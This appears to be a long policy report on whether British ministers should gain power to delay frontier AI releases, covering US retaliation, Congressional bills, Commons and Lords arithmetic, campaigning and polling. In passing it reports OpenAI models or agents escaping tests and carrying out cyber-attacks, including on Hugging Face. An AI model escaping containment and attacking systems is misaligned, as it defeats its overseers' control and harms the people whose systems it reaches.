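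Trump says publicly that the United States must beat China in AI and that other countries should not set rules for it. In September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A British minister who held back an American model would be making a judgement that Trump says belongs to him.

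Trump has opposed such judgements at home too. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among his achievements a December 2025 order meant to protect American AI companies from the cost of differing state laws. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. California's 2025 law requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not let the state stop a release. An administration that fights state laws milder than a hold is unlikely to accept a hold from London on principle.

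In practice the Trump administration has become more cautious about AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) identifies two directives as the turning point: an executive order on AI security of 2 June and a national security memorandum four days later. The order invites companies to let the government vet their most capable models for national security risks (Associated Press, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had hastily dismantled in its first year. In July, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and carried out thousands of cyber-attacks, Trump told a reporter that he was "looking at controls". *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he also warned against restricting American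 companies so much that China overtook them.

The American system therefore resembles the British one more than Trump's remarks suggest. In both countries, companies agree to testing, and no general law lets officials stop a launch because of the results. But ABC News put the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's. By then the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

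But the American government has more influence over the companies than its testing budget suggests. It used that influence over Mythos and Fable in June 2026 and over AISI's access in September. It evidently accepts governments delaying access to a model for security reasons, but objects when other governments do this to American companies or before American officials have had their turn.

This creates a difficulty for a British hold that did not arise in the four earlier disputes. If American testers found the same dangerous flaw as AISI, they could ask the company to postpone the launch everywhere, and Britain would not need to use its power. Ministers would need it mainly when American officials had missed the flaw, thought it minor or decided to let the model go ahead. A hold would then look like a criticism of the American test as well as of the company. AISI could reduce the offence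 by sharing its findings with the American institute before advising ministers, and the Technology Prosperity Deal gives the two institutes a reason to work that closely. But a hold would still cause offence if the Americans had read the findings and disagreed.

### What if Congress created the same power?

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

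| Proposal | Sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

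The MONITOR Act is stricter than anything British ministers have considered. It would keep a model off the market until officials approved it, whereas a British hold would let a model launch unless a minister intervened.

If any of these became law, Britain could pass a hold power much more easily. USTR would struggle to call a British power unreasonable if the American government had a similar one. Companies would also have less reason to fear the British precedent, because other countries would be copying Washington. Reynolds's argument that no country can do this alone would lose most of its force, since the country with most of the companies would have done it.

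Britain would also gain less from its own power to hold a release. If an American regulator blocked a model, the developer would probably not launch it in Britain either. The British power would therefore matter mainly for models that American regulators had approved, and overruling an American approval would be a more serious diplomatic step than acting where no American regulator had taken a view.

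British ministers should not plan around these bills. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto whatever passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in mid-2027, they would not apply until about the end of 2028, some eight months before the latest date for the next British general election.

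Compulsory testing has some support among Trump's own voters. *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities* (Cochrane, 2026) cites a poll for the Institute for Family Studies in which 82 per cent of Americans, and 90 per cent of Trump voters, favoured it. The institute is a conservative group and Cochrane was arguing for stronger rules, so the exact figures deserve some caution. They still make it harder for the White House to tell its supporters that a British safety test is an attack on America. However, the pollsters asked about support for testing, not about support for letting a foreign government act on the results.

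### The case that retaliation would be likely and costly

Almost every complaint Washington has made about British technology policy would also apply to a hold. It would affect American companies in the industry that Trump considers most important, and it would come from a country that had promised to promote American AI exports. According to TaxWatch, American technology groups already favour retaliating against the UK for its digital services tax. They would have a stronger argument against a hold, because it could stop a sale altogether, whereas the tax takes 2 per cent of the proceeds.

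The retaliation would not have to be proportionate. When USTR set its tariffs in 2021, it considered how much tax American companies would pay. A tariff calculated that way for one 30-day hold would be very small. But CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* reports that in June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100 per cent tariff on the exports of countries that levy such a tax. Even a one-in-twenty chance of losing the car quota for a year has an expected cost of $30 million, more than the developer would lose in British revenue. Raising the general tariff from 10 to 20 per cent would add up to $6.5 billion a year in tariffs at 2025 trade levels, before allowing for exemptions and lost sales. Manufacturers with no part in the dispute would pay, and they would complain to Reynolds. *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*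 (Koopman, 2026) reports that business groups have warned that a dispute over big technology companies could cost manufacturers billions.

British officials appear to believe the threat. Days before Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats sought to reassure the Trump administration that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). American officials could present even a narrowly drafted hold power as a breach of that reassurance.

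The power could also become part of a wider argument about Europe. Benton (2026) reports in *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* that in September Greer called Britain's adherence to EU rules "a problem" for expanding the trade deal. Because the European Commission can already restrict or withdraw models under the AI Act, Greer could describe a British hold power as another case of Britain following EU rules, even if none of it came from EU law.

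### The case that the threat is overrated

A four-week hold would end before US officials had written a complaint about it, let alone imposed a tariff through the usual trade procedures. USTR took a year to go from opening its investigation of the UK's digital services tax to announcing tariffs, and it suspended them the same day. Since the Supreme Court's ruling, the president can no longer use emergency powers to impose immediate tariffs on Britain.

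Retaliation would also hurt Americans. The United States sold Britain $33 billion more in goods than it bought in 2025, and Britain was the largest foreign market for American services, at $110.8 billion. American companies had $1.1 trillion invested in Britain, more than anywhere else. Few of them would want a trade war so that one developer could launch a product a month sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI might not ask for retaliation either, since both postponed models of their own this autumn.

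US officials would find it harder to object to a hold justified on security grounds than to a tax, because the Trump administration itself vets models and restricts access to them for security reasons. If AISI could show American officials that outsiders can take over a model's agents, they would have to consider the risk to US hospitals and power companies, and some might privately welcome the extra month.

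Burnham is also less anxious to please Trump than Starmer was. Piper (2026), in *UK's Burnham heads to US with pragmatism in mind for Trump meeting*, describes his vow to press British interests even when they conflict with the president's. His willingness to discuss the digital services tax suggests that the vow has limits, but it does not commit him to abolishing the tax. If a government can spend six years defending a tax that costs mostly American companies £800 million a year, it can probably defend a single delay that costs one of them far less.

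### Why Washington could punish a law more easily than an order

The timing argument is convincing for a single order but much less so for the law behind it. A hold power would stay on the statute book, so USTR could investigate it for as long as it liked. Ministers would also have to publish the bill months before the power could be used, giving Greer plenty of time to raise it in the trade talks. Fear of tariffs is therefore a better reason to hesitate over passing the power than over using it. That reason is weaker if the power is limited to short delays and serious security flaws, because American negotiators already have bigger complaints about tax, food and online speech.

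If a minister were about to sign an order, the more immediate risk would be to AISI's access to American models. The White House could ask American companies to withhold their next models from British testers, as it did in September, although Britain had done nothing to provoke that request. Doing so again would require no investigation, tariff or vote in Congress, and American consumers would not notice.

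## Where in Parliament would support come from?

Parliament would almost certainly give ministers a power to hold frontier AI releases if they asked for one, but no group of MPs or peers has the votes to impose it against their wishes. Members of all three largest parties want stricter AI law, and a committee of MPs has described the lack of a power to halt deployment as a gap that should be filled. However, only about 7 per cent of MPs had signed the main campaign for binding rules by May 2026.

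### The numbers

Labour won 411 of the 650 Commons seats in 2024 and had 404 by 24 August 2026. The Speaker, the three deputy speakers and the seven Sinn Féin MPs do not vote. According to the Institute for Government's *How big is the Labour government’s majority?*, that leaves 403 Labour votes against 236 for everyone else, a working majority of 167.

The seat totals below come from UK Parliament's *State of the parties* in June, when three seats were vacant. The last column counts the MPs that ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* listed in May. ControlAI is a campaign group that wants binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and a ban on superintelligence.

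| Party | MPs, June 2026 | Signed ControlAI's statement, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 402 | 25 |
| Conservative | 116 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 |
| Independents | 13 | 0 |
| Reform UK | 8 | 0 |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 7 | 5 |
| Sinn Féin | 7 | 0 |
| Democratic Unionist Party | 5 | 0 |
| Green | 5 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| SDLP and Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 3 | 2 |
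| Four parties with one MP each | 4 | 0 |
| Speaker and vacant seats | 4 | 0 |

A government bill would pass the Commons unless at least 84 Labour MPs joined the whole opposition in voting against it. The Institute for Government puts the number at 83, but by its own count the government would still win by one vote if 83 rebelled.

Labour holds well under half the seats in the Lords. Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and crossbenchers (peers who belong to no party) can outvote it when they agree. By custom, though, peers do not block a bill that carries out a manifesto promise. If they did, the Parliament Acts would let the Commons pass it without them after about a year. Ministers could say that a power to hold releases fulfils Labour's 2024 promise of "binding regulation", and peers could answer that stopping a launch was never in the manifesto. Even so, the Lords would be more likely to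 narrow the power than to reject it.

An amendment that ministers oppose needs the same 84 Labour rebels and every opposition MP, from the Greens to Reform UK. If the Conservatives abstained, about 140 Labour MPs would have to rebel. In June, the Cyber Bill amendment on dependence on foreign technology got 77 votes in the Commons.

Rebel MPs sometimes win without a vote. In June 2025 more than 120 Labour MPs signed a motion to stop Starmer's welfare bill, and ministers dropped its main cuts to disability benefits because they feared losing. Those MPs had constituents who stood to lose thousands of pounds a year. Hardly any constituent will write to an MP because the government lacks the power to delay an AI model, so a rebellion on that scale over a hold is hard to imagine without a serious incident.

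### What the business committee asked for

Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has made the fullest parliamentary case for a hold power in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November. When he opened the inquiry in October, Byrne said that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. Only one of the 11, Labour's Chris Bloore, was on ControlAI's list of supporters in May, so the report shows support beyond the campaign's existing backers.

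The committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework and made recommendations on each.

| Gap | Why it matters for a hold |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | A minister has no agreed standard for calling a model too dangerous to launch |
| No statutory access to models | AISI can test before release only if the developer agrees |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Officials depend partly on the developer's own account |
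| Too little control over training, containment and companies' own use of unreleased models | A release hold would not reach these activities |
| No evidence of safety required before release | The developer can launch without proving anything |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Officials may not hear of earlier failures that would justify a delay |
| No powers to restrict or halt deployment | This is the missing hold power |
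| Too few safeguards for irreversible release | A hold on an open-weight model is useless once its files are public |
| Weak liability and redress | Developers have less reason to delay a risky model themselves |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff who know of a flaw may not warn officials in time |

Statutory access, evidence of safety before release and the power to stop a release matter most for a hold. In the example of the Tuesday launch, statutory access would let AISI test the model even if the Californian company refused. A duty to provide evidence would require the company to show that its repair worked, so AISI would no longer have to prove that it didn't. The power to stop the launch would settle any remaining disagreement between them.

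A law that required access and evidence but gave no power to stop a release would only make testing compulsory. A power to "restrict or halt deployment" is wider than a release hold, because ministers could also use it to withdraw a model already on sale or limit it to certain customers. That would make it more useful in an emergency, but it would also alarm companies more, because it could affect products their customers already relied on.

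On who should decide, the committee wrote that decisions about acceptable risks "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". That favours an order by a minister, with AISI giving advice. The committee did not think that any single law would be enough, and suggested that Britain may need five approaches together:

- targeted laws against known risks;
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm;
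- a framework of digital rights, with remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- an international convention on AI safety.

It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new legislation would work together. That request is broad enough that ministers could publish the strategy, promise to pursue the convention during the G20 presidency and say they were acting on the report, all without creating a power to stop a release.

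The committee presents its recommendations as a way to grow the economy. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, which it equates to up to £38 billion of extra output a year. It argues that Britain will get the full benefit only if people trust AI, and that the country could sell its testing expertise abroad. This is a good argument to put to a government that cares about growth, but the figures estimate what AI might be worth, not how much of that Britain would lose without a hold power.

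Governments normally reply to select committees within two months, so a reply is due by 18 January 2027. Reynolds, whose department the committee scrutinises, has since rejected a compulsory testing law. The government will therefore probably decline the power to stop but welcome faster incident reporting, which is part of Burnham's principle of openness, and international cooperation, which he puts ahead of a British law.

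Byrne has not made that refusal politically difficult. When Burnham read out his principles on 30 November, Byrne called them "really good to hear" and said they echoed his committee's report, although they included no power to stop a launch. He then asked whether the laboratories would go along with them. A chair has good reason to encourage a prime minister who is moving towards his position, but ministers may conclude that they can keep the committee's support while giving it much less than it asked for.

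### The human rights committee and the "kill switch"

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, wants a wider law. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September after ten evidence sessions, calls for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions. The committee also wants to stop developers from passing liability to the usually less powerful organisations that deploy their systems.

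Most of the harms the Joint Committee on Human Rights described come from the use of AI. They include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, facial recognition in public places and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause. A four-week delay to a new model would do little about any of these, because an employer, for example, can misuse a model that passed every safety test. The proposed new regulator would be more relevant, because Parliament could give it the power to hold releases. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the regulator should have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". However, the government's November reply defended the existing regulators.

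Supporters of regulation disagree about what a bill should do. Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. A bill covering both would attract more supporters but also more opponents. Kyle's plan to combine frontier safety with copyright went wrong because it added opponents in this way.

In an amendment to the Cyber Bill, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed the "kill switch" that ministers rejected in September. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the amendment included a power to shut down data centres when national security was at risk. Clement-Jones called it a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure.

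Sobel had tried something similar in the Commons in March with his amendment on "last-resort" powers. According to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, he drafted it with ControlAI's help, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. A minister could have ordered the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in an emergency, which the amendment defined as a reasonable likelihood of one of three things:

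- large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure;
- serious damage to national security;
- severe harm to human life on a large scale.

That threshold is too high for most release holds. In the example, AISI wants four weeks to find out how serious the flaw is. If it already knew that mass harm was reasonably likely, it would ask for a longer delay. Sobel's proposal would have let ministers act in the most extreme cases, but not in the ordinary case where testers are worried but unsure.

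Still, these proposals attracted Conservatives and Liberal Democrats who might not support routine control over releases. The peer who asked in June for a power to delay launches went further than Sobel or Clement-Jones, but did so in a question to a minister, and Parliament does not vote on questions.

### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024 with no contacts among them. By 5 May 2026, lgonza reports, 125 politicians had signed its statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff did most of the work in more than 160 meetings, and roughly half the politicians they met who were not already supporters went on to sign. These figures come from ControlAI, and members of a group that works with it wrote the assessment,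 but the published list of names supports the basic claim.

The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The statement doesn't mention delaying a release, so a signatory could consistently vote for compulsory testing and against a hold.

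Several signatories are influential among their colleagues. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, is leading the effort in the Lords. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister, have also led the push. Viscount Camrose, AI minister under Sunak, has also signed.

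In September more than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter asking Burnham to back a ban on superintelligence. They included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, once head of the civil service, according to Stan. Former ministers know how government works and have less to fear from the whips, the MPs who enforce party discipline. But most have no chance of returning to office, so ministers can ignore them more safely than they can an ambitious backbencher.

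The campaign has had much less contact with ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. The comparison is not quite fair, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers and companies concentrate on ministers. A minister who meets a company also does not necessarily agree with it. But this difference in focus favours the companies, because ministers control what gets into a bill.

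Climate campaigns show that wide support in Parliament does not guarantee a new law. Zero Hour has won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers for its Climate and Nature Bill since 2020, far more than ControlAI has, but the bill has not become law. Friends of the Earth launched its own climate campaign in 2005 and got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion for it. That campaign succeeded because ministers adopted the proposal as their own. Eighteen months after the launch, the government put a climate bill in the Queen's Speech, and it became the Climate Change Act 2008.

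### Who might vote for a hold?

**Labour.** The most influential Labour supporters of regulation chair committees. Sobel and Byrne have asked for legislation. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, has been more cautious. After several OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, she wrote to Narayan in September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. MPs, not ministers, elected Byrne and Onwurah as chairs, so they can criticise the government without losing their posts.

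The 25 Labour signatories of ControlAI's statement include some of the party's most frequent rebels. John McDonnell, Rachael Maskell, Brian Leishman and Neil Duncan-Jordan have all lost the whip during this Parliament for voting against the government, and later regained it. Whips expect such MPs to rebel and plan for it. They would worry more about Anneliese Dodds, a former party chair who signed, or about newer MPs such as Andrew Ranger and Michael Wheeler. To defeat the government, the rebels would need at least another 59 Labour MPs, most of whom usually vote as the whips ask.

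Supporters of a hold could at least quote ministers. Narayan told Parliament in October that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their technology. That is hard to reconcile with leaving the final decision on a launch to the company, though Narayan was arguing for AISI and stronger defences.

The Liberal Democrats, with 72 MPs, matter more than all the other likely opposition supporters together. Their 2024 manifesto promised a framework for regulating AI across all sectors, Clement-Jones proposed the kill switch, and its members sit on both committees that asked for legislation. Yet Wera Hobhouse was the only Liberal Democrat MP on ControlAI's list in May. The statement's language about extinction may have put others off. If so, a hold justified by hospital safety would appeal to them more than one justified by the risks of superintelligence.

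**Greens, SNP, Plaid Cymru and the smaller Northern Irish parties.** All four Plaid MPs and four of the five Greens had signed by May. Plaid's Ben Lake secured the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber, scheduled for 19 November, to call for binding rules (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). The Greens' 2024 manifesto asked for a precautionary approach to AI. Plaid, the Greens, the SNP, the SDLP and Alliance are the most reliable supporters of a hold outside Labour, but they have only 19 MPs between them.

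The Conservative Party is divided, and its supporters of regulation are mostly in the Lords. In January the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In June fellow Conservative Lord Holmes argued for an AI bill covering every sector. In the same debate Lord Harper, a former cabinet minister, opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to balance safety against their duties on growth (Parallel Parliament). Harper's objection does not rule out a hold ordered by a minister, because that needs no new regulator.

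The Conservative frontbench in the Commons has shown more interest in growth and in limits on ministers' powers. In a December 2025 debate, Ben Spencer asked about growth (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025), and the minister replied with a list of new AI growth zones (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On the Cyber Bill, Spencer pressed for Parliament to see the directions that ministers issue. Together, these interventions suggest that the party's argument against a hold would be that the government was giving itself a vague power over a successful industry, though neither amounts to a policy against one.

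The three Conservative MPs who signed ControlAI's statement are all on the party's right or close to it. They are Sir John Whittingdale, Sir Desmond Swayne and Bob Blackman, whom Conservative backbenchers elected to chair their 1922 Committee in 2024. More MPs like them might support a hold if it were presented as a national security measure, but probably not if it were presented as consumer protection.

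None of Reform UK's eight MPs had signed by May. In July 2025 the party promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which it regards as a threat to free speech. It would probably also object to a minister delaying an American model, because it objects to Ofcom regulating American platforms and its leader, Nigel Farage, is a long-standing ally of Trump. This is an inference from its position on online regulation, but Reform's votes would matter only in a very close division.

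If every Liberal Democrat, SNP, Green, Plaid, SDLP and Alliance MP voted for a hold, along with ControlAI's 25 Labour signatories, it would have 116 votes. Adding all the Conservatives who can vote would bring the total to about 230. That is still some 90 short of a majority with every MP present, and only Labour has enough other MPs to make up the difference.

### What the copyright fight showed

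In 2025 peers tried to impose an AI rule that ministers did not want. The Data (Use and Access) Bill dealt mainly with things like digital identity and the sharing of customer data. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, used it to propose making AI companies disclose which copyright works they had used in training. In January peers added her proposals to the bill by 145 votes to 126, but the Commons removed them.

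Between 12 May and 4 June, peers defeated the government four more times on revised versions of the amendment, by majorities of 147, 171, 126 and 105. MPs reversed each defeat. On 14 May they voted 297 to 168 to reject the amendment, on the stated grounds that it would cost public money. By custom, peers do not insist on an amendment rejected for that reason, so Kidron had to redraft hers. The Lords gave way on 11 June, and the bill became law later that month without a duty of disclosure.

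Kidron never came close to winning in the Commons, even though she had advantages that a campaign for a hold would lack. Elton John, Paul McCartney and hundreds of other artists backed her, and so did national newspapers, whose own articles were at stake. Conservative peers voted with her in large numbers, although Sunak's government had tried to settle the same dispute with a voluntary code.

Peers did get ministers to accept a legal duty to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. By March 2026 ministers had also stopped describing a copyright exception for AI training, which artists had feared most, as their preferred option. The Lords had made an unpopular plan harder to pursue. But supporters of a hold want the government to start something, and that is much harder for the Lords to bring about than discouraging a plan.

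Ministers could concede a hold power more easily than Kidron's proposal, which would have placed a duty on them to make rules. A hold power would only allow a minister to issue an order, so ministers could leave it unused. Reynolds might not accept this distinction, since he fears that companies would react to the law itself.

### Could a private member's bill do it?

Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. ControlAI drafted it. According to ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems and create powers of monitoring and control. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that the bill would restrict their precursors.

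The bill would permanently ban systems that nobody has yet built, while a release hold would delay a model about to go on sale by a few weeks. Its restrictions on precursors could affect models much sooner than the ban, depending on what officials counted as a precursor.

Sobel put the bill down for second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 13 November. That was a Friday, when the Commons deals with backbenchers' bills. The rules for those Fridays make it very easy to stop a bill:

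- there are normally only 13 of them in a session;
- MPs who came near the top of an annual ballot go first, and Ten Minute Rule bills wait behind them;
- if time runs out before the House reaches a bill, one MP can block it by shouting "object";
- if opponents keep talking, supporters need 100 MPs to vote to end the debate;
- only a minister can propose the resolution that lets a bill spend public money.

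The 100 votes needed to close debate on a private member's bill would be hard to find even under favourable conditions. ControlAI's list of supporters had 44 MPs in May, and many MPs spend Fridays, when these bills are debated, in their constituencies. The money resolution is a greater obstacle, because a hold power would need public funding for testers, lawyers and perhaps a tribunal.

A private member's bill can fail even with government goodwill. The assisted dying bill, on which ministers stayed neutral, passed the Commons in June 2025 after long debates but ran out of time in the Lords. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* also attributes the failure of most private members' bills to limited parliamentary time.

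A backbench bill can still influence ministers. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government refused to support Sobel's bill but left open narrower measures against national security risks. Six weeks later, the government tabled its Cyber Bill clause. Sobel's bill may have contributed to this, though peers had been asking for AI provisions in the Cyber Bill since July.

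### The best route without ministers

If ministers oppose a hold power, its best chance is a Lords amendment to a government bill. Peers can win the vote, as they did on Kidron's amendments, and make MPs consider the subject in government time. But the Commons would almost certainly remove the power unless enough Labour MPs threatened to vote with the Lords.

Peers now have little chance of using the Cyber Bill to legislate for a release hold, because its report stage in the Lords is over and they can reopen the substance of the AI clause only if MPs change it. The Regulating for Growth Bill offers a better chance. Westminster Brief records that the minister pointed to that bill when peers asked about AI legislation in July, which makes it harder for the government to object if peers try to add AI safety measures to it. The clerks might still rule that an amendment on frontier models is outside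 the bill's scope.

To have a real chance, supporters would need Conservative peers to vote with them and perhaps 60 more Labour MPs to rebel. Limiting the power to short delays over serious security flaws could make it acceptable to Conservatives. Even then, ministers would probably offer a concession before the vote, as they did over welfare and copyright. They could easily accept a duty to report by a fixed date on whether Britain needs a hold power, and that might be enough to end the rebellion.

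## What do the public want, and have recent AI incidents changed it?

Large majorities of British adults want compulsory safety tests for AI and want the government to have the power to stop dangerous systems. Far fewer seem to see AI as one of the country's main problems, so ministers lose little by not taking that power. Public worry about AI grew in autumn 2026, during a run of incidents involving AI agents and cyber-attacks. A British release hold would probably not have prevented any of these incidents.

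### What people say they support

No pollster appears to have asked specifically about a release hold. The closest questions are about testing, proof of safety and powers to halt.

YouGov polled the public on several AI measures for ControlAI in January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports majority support for every measure, though support fell as the measures became more drastic. Compulsory testing by AISI had 82 per cent support, a licensing regime 71 per cent, and a ban on smarter-than-human AI 60 per cent. According to BGR, a technology news site, 87 per cent backed a law requiring developers to prove that a system is safe before releasing it.

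Other polls have found much the same as ControlAI's, which matters because a sponsor that wants strict rules may choose questions that make them sound reasonable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which also favours stronger regulation, polled 1,928 adults in September 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 82 per cent supported compulsory safety testing, the same as in ControlAI's poll. Most people in a poll by the Tony Blair Institute, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster, thought that government rather than companies should be mainly responsible for making AI safe. *UK Compass*, a report on a separate survey by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, contains the same result.

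| Fieldwork | Who ran or paid for it | Adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, with public research money | 3,513 | Would laws and regulation make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% yes |
| January 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 | Should AISI's testing of advanced models be compulsory? | 82% yes |
| May to June 2025 | Ipsos for the Tony Blair Institute | 3,727 | Is AI a risk or an opportunity for the economy? | 39% risk, 20% opportunity |
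| September 2025 | Ada Lovelace Institute | 1,928 | Should AI products wait until proved safe, "even if this slows things down"? | 89% yes |
| December 2025 | Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, with YouGov collecting the data | 2,911 | Trust companies to manage safety, or let government "investigate, audit, and halt risky AI systems"? | 10% companies, 78% government |

The December 2025 question is the most useful for judging public support for a hold power. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, which inflates figures like the 89 per cent. *UK Compass* instead made people choose between two positions, and 44 per cent of the whole sample said they strongly preferred government powers. But the alternative was to trust the companies, which few people do. A choice between a power to halt and compulsory testing without that power would have been harder, and much closer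 to the one ministers face.

Taken literally, the position the 89 per cent supported is also stricter than a hold. It would keep every AI product off the market until someone proved it safe, which nobody can do for a frontier model. They were probably expressing a general view that safety should come first.

*UK Compass* also suggests that the public would probably accept a hold more readily from an independent regulator than from a minister acting on AISI's advice. Eighty per cent of people distrusted the government's ability to control AI, and 54 per cent had no opinion of AISI. Independent regulators did best of all the institutions tested, with 26 points more favourable than unfavourable answers, while AISI had 8 points fewer. Voters would probably have little sympathy for the company whose release was held, since American AI companies scored minus 33.

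### Does support survive a mention of the cost?

Public support for regulating AI seems to hold when people are asked to weigh it against unspecified economic or competitive losses. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's September 2025 poll, almost three-quarters agreed that the government should restrict or ban some uses of AI on ethical or social grounds even if those uses brought economic benefit. Only 38 per cent thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

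The institute came closest to asking about lost access when it asked people whether they agreed that ministers should support British AI companies even if that meant doing without more powerful foreign products. Parker reports that less than a quarter disagreed, but some of the rest will have had no view. The question also paired the loss with support for British companies, which a hold would not offer.

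None of these questions describes how a hold would affect the people answering. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their worries. If a pollster told them that a minister was withholding a better version of the assistant on their phone for four weeks because of a security flaw, and that Americans could already use it, support would presumably be lower than 78 per cent. It might still be a majority, since people would keep the version they already had.

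Elena Simperl, who directs the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at King's College London, said the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but to do it better (Greenberg, *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*). She was commenting on a survey her university published in May 2026, which was about jobs and the economy and so is weak evidence about releases. In *UK Compass*, 65 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. But she is right that people can want rules without wanting delay. Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that people said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, which suggests that many want rules so that they can use it with less worry.

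### Support and salience

The support people express when a pollster asks about a policy is different from salience, which is how much the subject matters to them when nobody has brought it up. Most people support stricter food labelling, for example, but hardly anyone chooses a party because of it.

The usual British measure of salience is a monthly Ipsos survey that asks roughly 1,000 adults to name the most important issue facing the country, and then any other important issues (Ipsos' *Issues Index* (2025)). In February 2026 the top five answers were immigration (41 per cent), the economy (32), the NHS (26), inflation (21) and lack of faith in politicians (17), according to Ipsos' *Immigration continues to be seen as the most important issue facing Britain* (2026). AI was not in the top five, so at most 17 per cent of respondents named it, and the real figure was probably much lower.

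AI does not seem to have become one of the public's top concerns over the autumn. In October the top issues were immigration (40 per cent), the economy (31 per cent) and inflation (30 per cent) (Ipsos' *Seven in ten (70%) Britons expect Labour to increase personal taxes* (2026)). In November inflation rose seven points and immigration fell three, leaving both at 37 per cent (Ipsos' *Inflation concern rises to join immigration as the biggest issue facing Britain* (2026)). Ipsos's summaries for those two months do not mention AI, and Ipsos would probably have included it if it had overtaken the NHS.

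Burnham has a different impression. On 30 November he told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in salience since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He may be right about Westminster, where ministers, MPs and journalists had discussed little else for some days, but an issue can preoccupy politicians long before it affects many people's votes.

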